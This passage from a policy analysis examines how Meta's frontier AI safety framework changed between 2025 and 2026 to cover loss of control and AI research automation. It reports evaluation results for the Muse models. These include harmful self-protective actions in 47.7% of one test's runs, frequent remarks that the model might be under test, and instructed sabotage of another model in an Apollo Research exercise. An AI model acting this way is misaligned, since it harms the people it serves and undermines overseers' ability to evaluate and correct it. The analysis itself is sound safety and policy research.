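| The risk is speculative | Rejected for loss of control. A developer may still judge AI research automation an unlikely cause of it | Partly accepted. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| No path to harm has been shown | Rejected for loss of control. The developer must write the scenarios itself | Largely accepted, unless a path leads to one of the listed incidents |
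| No threshold can be measured | Rejected for loss of control, which needs measurable tiers. Other risks can have other criteria | Partly accepted. A developer must describe its thresholds but chooses the capabilities they cover |
| It is a problem for the leading laboratories | Generally accepted up to 10²⁵ operations, with some relief above that | Accepted up to 10²⁶ operations. Smaller companies above that need no framework |
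| It is too early | Rejected for loss of control. The developer needs a tier it hasn't reached and a forecast | Accepted in practice. Yearly reviews set no deadline for adding a capability |

California's legislature said it exempted smaller companies to avoid burdening those behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide which developers the law covers. California therefore accepts the fourth reason only for now, subject to this annual review.

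xAI's doubts about exact scenarios for losing control don't excuse it from covering that risk, because it signed the chapter that requires this. Other developers may be giving regulators reasons that the public can't see. California exempts summaries of internal-use assessments from its public records law, and the EU's AI Office sees frameworks in full. A developer could therefore have explained to a regulator why it leaves out AI research automation while its public framework still says nothing.

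## Meta's change of position between 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Meta explained why it had kept its framework narrow. It chose to concentrate on a few urgent catastrophes and set aside "theoretical risks". On 7 April 2026 it published a second version, which includes a threat scenario and a test for AI research automation. The risk still has no category of its own, but Meta now has to check its models for it. Comparing the two versions is useful because it shows which of its earlier positions Meta gave up and which difficulties it worked around.

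### From an attacker's tool to a threat scenario

In 2025, Meta mentioned automated AI research only as something that could make a model easier to enhance. In version 2, Meta gives it a place in a longer chain:

1. The risk domain is loss of control, which Meta added to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological risks.
2. One outcome in that domain is that Meta loses the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deploying it.
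3. The first scenario leading to that outcome is that AI development speeds up until new capabilities and behaviours appear faster than the company can evaluate them.
4. The enabling capability is autonomous AI R&D, meaning that a model can consistently do, by itself, the kind of tasks that a researcher does to advance AI.

Clymer and colleagues had described much the same route the year before, with capabilities advancing faster than testing. The scenario covers Meta's own research as well as outsiders' use of its models. Meta writes that loss of control may be about as likely with a model used only by its staff as with one it releases.

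Meta also removed the sentence about theoretical risks. In the same passage, it now says its approach directs effort towards the highest-priority risks "while enabling systematic evaluation of emergent, less substantiated risks".

Version 2 also has a watch list for dangers that Meta wants to investigate but can't yet measure well enough. It includes radiological and nuclear risks, and AI that controls physical machinery such as drone swarms. Meta instead placed AI research automation among the outcomes for which it has "more mature, measurable threat models". So by April 2026 Meta thought it could test for AI research automation more rigorously than for nuclear risk, which many other frameworks include under CBRN.

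### A failed safeguard counts as the outcome

Meta defines its cybersecurity outcomes by large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, but defines its loss-of-control outcomes by an earlier event, the failure of a control mechanism. A control mechanism is a technical or organisational measure that lets people direct, modify, contain or shut down AI. Meta says its internal research found that many routes to loss of control involve the failure of the same few mechanisms, while many of the final harms are impossible to foresee. It therefore focuses on protecting those mechanisms instead of trying to list every possible disaster. Similarly, the operator of a nuclear plant treats a loss of cooling as an emergency before anyone is hurt.

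This lets Meta avoid the hardest part of the threat model, which is describing how people would die. Meta only has to show how faster research could defeat its testing, which it can simulate. For the rest, it assumes in a footnote that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once an AI system stopped performing as intended. Meta considers it unrealistic to assume that a system would always perform as intended.

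The assumption has three steps:

1. A control mechanism fails, and people can't restore it.
2. Sooner or later, an AI system does something that nobody intended.
3. Nobody can correct it, and the harm becomes catastrophic.

The second step is plausible if one waits long enough. If a system has a probability *p* of a serious malfunction each year, and the years are independent, then over *n* years:

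Chance of at least one malfunction = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. With a hundred independent systems of this kind, the chance of at least one occurrence would reach 63% in a single year.

The third step is harder to accept because most malfunctions aren't catastrophic. Meta partly addresses this by considering loss of control only for systems with "potential for significant real-world impact", but the severity of a failure still depends on what the system is connected to.

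The first step is the weakest for AI research automation, because a developer that falls behind on testing can often stop and catch up. Meta defines loss of control as a situation where people *cannot feasibly regain* control, so falling behind may lead to loss of control but does not yet meet that definition.

The assumption still seems reasonable for planning, because a company can treat the loss of its main safety check as serious without knowing exactly what would follow. But a sceptic who in 2025 wanted a complete path to harm won't find one in version 2, because Meta now asks for a shorter path.

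### The two-stage test

Meta calls the first stage a capability checkpoint. A model reaches this checkpoint if it can "autonomously and consistently" complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional familiar with them at least two hours. If a model reaches none of the loss-of-control checkpoints, Meta rates its risk in that domain as "moderate or lower" and requires no specific safeguards.

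A model that reaches the checkpoint goes on to enhanced evaluation. Here Meta looks for either of two things:

- The model can complete research tasks representative of the work of a senior research engineer improving AI capabilities at Meta.
- AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates.

Meta joins these with "and/or", so meeting one is probably enough. A model that meets the standard gets further threat modelling and a safety case before Meta decides whether its risk is high or critical.

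Meta defines a substantial acceleration by how quickly a model saturates new benchmarks. Saturating a benchmark usually means scoring so high that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. The model must do this within six months of a benchmark's publication in several important areas, such as mathematical reasoning, scientific knowledge, multimodal reasoning (which combines text with images or other inputs) and agentic tasks. The pattern must also hold for at least two of the latest benchmarks in each area within 18 months. If Meta used all four of these areas, a model would have to saturate at least eight benchmarks.

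This rule has an advantage over the rates of progress that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Benchmark scores are often public, so an outsider could check much of the result without a company's internal records.

But how long a benchmark takes to saturate depends on how hard it is. If benchmark designers write harder tests as models improve, the rate of progress could double while every benchmark still took a year to saturate. Meta gives no historical figure for comparison and doesn't specify what score counts as saturation.

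The rule also doesn't depend on what caused the improvement, whereas Anthropic's threshold does. Meta claims that after rebuilding its AI systems over nine months, it could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick model with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026). A gain like that could help a new model saturate benchmarks quickly even if people had done nearly all the research.

It is also unclear whose models count. Meta unveiled Muse Spark, its first model under the new framework, on 8 April 2026. However capable the model was, it came too late to saturate any benchmark released before October 2025 within six months of that benchmark's release. If Meta counts only its own models, the result will depend partly on when it releases them, and a developer behind the frontier will rarely meet the condition. If it counts the best model from any company, the rule measures the industry's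 progress and reveals little about the model Meta is testing.

### Applying the test to industry figures

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of when the best models reached Meta's two-hour checkpoint. The answer depends on the word "consistently".

If "consistently" means succeeding half the time, the best models passed two hours between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. METR's January 2026 figure for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, and would still be 171 minutes if METR's later correction reduced it by the full 20%. If "consistently" means succeeding 80% of the time, the best models didn't pass two hours until May 2026, at least nine months later. Meta published its framework between the two dates. On the first reading, other companies' models had passed the checkpoint at least seven months before Meta wrote it, while on the second, no model had passed it yet.

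Elsewhere in the framework, Meta describes the same checkpoint as completing such tasks "in most cases", which suggests a success rate above half. A company that wanted 95% reliability would put the date later still. METR's tasks also differ from Meta's, so these dates are only illustrative.

The six-month rule is just as sensitive to how a test is run. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that an agent has to work out without instructions, appeared in March 2026, when the best AI score was below 1%. In early September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Only the second score would count as saturation within six months.

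FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took longer. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and Epoch AI declared it saturated about 14 months later, in September 2026. If these were the latest benchmarks in agentic tasks and mathematics, only the agentic one would pass, and only on a generous reading. Meta would still need a second benchmark in each area before it could conclude that progress had accelerated.

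### What Meta found when it tested its Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes the first use of the new test. Meta measured three abilities.

Meta tested Muse Spark's software engineering on the hard subset of SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The model solved 42.9% of them, below the roughly 50% that Meta takes as a sign that a model has the basic engineering skill to progress towards automating AI research. These problems take a person more than one hour, while the framework specifies two hours. The test is therefore a cautious early trigger, since a model should reach 50% on one-hour tasks before it does so on longer ones.

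On 30 machine learning engineering competitions from MLE-Bench, Muse Spark scored well enough for a medal 15.8% of the time, against a reference level of 60%. It had up to 24 hours for each task but typically submitted after about four. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well enough for a medal in 52% of its attempts, but Meta found signs that the model had memorized some winning solutions during training.

AIRS-Bench tests whether an agent can do research from start to finish. It gives the agent 20 problems from machine learning papers without any starting code, so the agent has to think of an approach, run experiments and improve on the results. Muse Spark beat the best published human result on five of the 20, though on two of those five it did so in fewer than half of its ten attempts.

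Meta rated the loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower. It says the levels in these tests are reference points that don't automatically decide the rating. It also warns that some test problems come from public websites and may have been in the model's training data, which would make the model look more capable than it is.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed in July. The new model solved 24 of the 42 problems (57%) in the hard SWE-Bench subset at least once, three more than the 50% reference level. If Meta used the same 42 problems in April, the earlier score of 42.9% corresponds to 18 problems.

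This result prompted Meta to run enhanced evaluations. Muse Spark 1.1 beat expert results on seven of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks, two more than its predecessor, but was inconsistent across the rest. Meta concluded that the model couldn't reliably run key AI research tasks over a sustained period and kept the rating at moderate or lower.

The trigger worked much as Meta intended, since a modest improvement led to more testing within three months. Counting a problem as solved after one success is a much looser standard than requiring a model to solve it "consistently", but for a trigger, the looser standard errs toward more testing.

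The second stage is less convincing. AIRS-Bench takes its problems from published papers, so it is only a proxy for the work of a senior research engineer at Meta. The framework doesn't specify how many tasks a model would have to complete to match that engineer. Krishna and colleagues didn't set a threshold for matching an expert either when they tested Nova Premier for Amazon. The missing threshold didn't matter in these two cases because both models were far enough below expert level, but it will matter when a model gets close to that level.

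Meta also sets limits on how a model behaves once it reaches a checkpoint. Its example limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and harmful actions in at most 50% of runs on Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether an agent will cause harm to protect itself or its goals. The first Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of the Agentic Misalignment runs, and Muse Spark 1.1 did so in 1.1%. But about 79% of Muse Spark 1.1's runs included a remark that it might be in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

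Another result concerns the danger that research agents corrupt the systems they build. When Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, told the first Muse Spark to sabotage another model by training it to behave maliciously, it completed several short tasks. Apollo had explicitly instructed it to do so and had removed all monitoring, so the result shows that the model was able to sabotage another model, not that it was inclined to. Meta reported the finding but did not let it affect the model's rating, because it considered the methods for testing this ability too immature. Meta's main scenario for AI research automation is about speed, so a model that sabotaged its successors without accelerating research could still pass the test for that scenario.

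### Wider triggers and weaker responses

Meta made several other changes in version 2, some stricter and some looser.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Response at the critical threshold | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Response at the high threshold | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Main standard for the most serious ratings | The model uniquely enables a threat scenario | The model substantially contributes to one |
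| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to be more capable in a risk domain than Meta's existing models, among others, and those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |

The wider coverage matters because Meta is catching up with its rivals. Under the narrower 2025 definition, which resembled NVIDIA's, a Muse model slightly behind theirs might have fallen outside the framework. Meta also now needs to find only that a model is a "material factor" in making a disaster possible. That change matters because AI research automation will rarely be the only factor.

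The change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" is smaller than it sounds. Meta's 2025 framework already allowed development to resume once the company had found adequate safeguards. In 2026, Meta still promises to continue developing a critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and reduced the risk to moderate or lower with validated safeguards. But in 2025 it promised to pause while it investigated and to limit access to a small number of experts. It now promises "heightened access controls", and its summary table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which leaves much to Meta's judgement.

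Meta's promise to complete risk assessments first could be the most valuable part of the framework for AI research automation. If Meta kept it, a critical model couldn't help build its successor faster than Meta could test it. At the high threshold, Meta makes only deployment conditional on safeguards. Meta defines deployment to include internal use but says some requirements don't apply to every type of deployment, so it isn't clear whether a high-risk model could continue doing Meta's research.

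The safeguards are still at an early stage. Meta plans to find a way, in the near term, to track how much autonomous research affects the rate of AI progress. Until it has one, it will struggle to tell whether its development is outpacing its evaluations. It promises to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and to send summaries to the relevant authorities "as appropriate", with faster updates if capabilities rise unusually quickly.

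### Why Meta changed its position

Meta promises to record a justification for each update in the framework's change log, but the log for version 2 lists the changes without reasons. Any explanation therefore has to come from other parts of the framework, Meta's other statements, or the timing.

There is some documentary evidence that growing model capabilities prompted the change. Meta's announcement of version 2 links the new loss-of-control section to models becoming more advanced. But Muse Spark's results can't have shown Meta that the danger had arrived, since the model fell well short of the reference levels. The strongest public evidence of faster research, including METR's report on Anthropic, appeared only months later. Meta was probably responding to the progress it expected in models, and it wrote the test before its own models could pass it. Improved threat modelling also has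 documentary support, at least as the reason for the new section's structure, because Meta says it chose the outcomes based on its own research into how people could lose control.

**Meta's superintelligence programme** also fits the timing of the change. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that the company reorganised its AI work around superintelligence in June 2025, between the two versions of its framework. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta had seen "early glimpses of self-improvement with the models". Version 2 opens with Meta's aim of bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone".

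Meta's change of position may be less of a reversal than it looks. In 2025 Meta excluded some risks on the grounds that its technology might not plausibly present them. That reason no longer applied to AI research automation once Meta was trying to build superintelligence and reporting signs of self-improvement. The superintelligence programme is well documented, but its link to the new framework is an inference.

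The reorganisation also brought in new people. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI as a way to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and the best staff of its safety and evaluation laboratory. People who had built evaluations professionally may have been more ready to write one for AI research, though nothing public shows who drafted the new section.

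New law probably shaped the document, although Meta doesn't name any law as a reason. Its computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches SB 53's, and its definition of loss of control is close to the EU Code's. Meta also reviews its framework at least every twelve months and looks 12 months ahead, as the Code requires. Meta had refused to sign the Code, and it departed from it by leaving out harmful manipulation and putting radiological and nuclear risks on its watch list. Legal pressure might explain why Meta added loss of control, but not why it also wrote a test for AI research automation, which neither the Code nor SB 53 specifically requires.

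**Outside criticism** is the explanation with the least evidence. The Center for AI Policy had objected to the phrase "uniquely enable", and Meta replaced it as the main standard. Meta also says it follows the work of other companies, academics, policymakers and civil society groups. By April 2026, several of those companies had included AI research automation in their safety frameworks for more than a year, and the Frontier Model Forum had described an emerging consensus on it. Critics or other companies may have persuaded Meta, but Meta doesn't credit either for the change.
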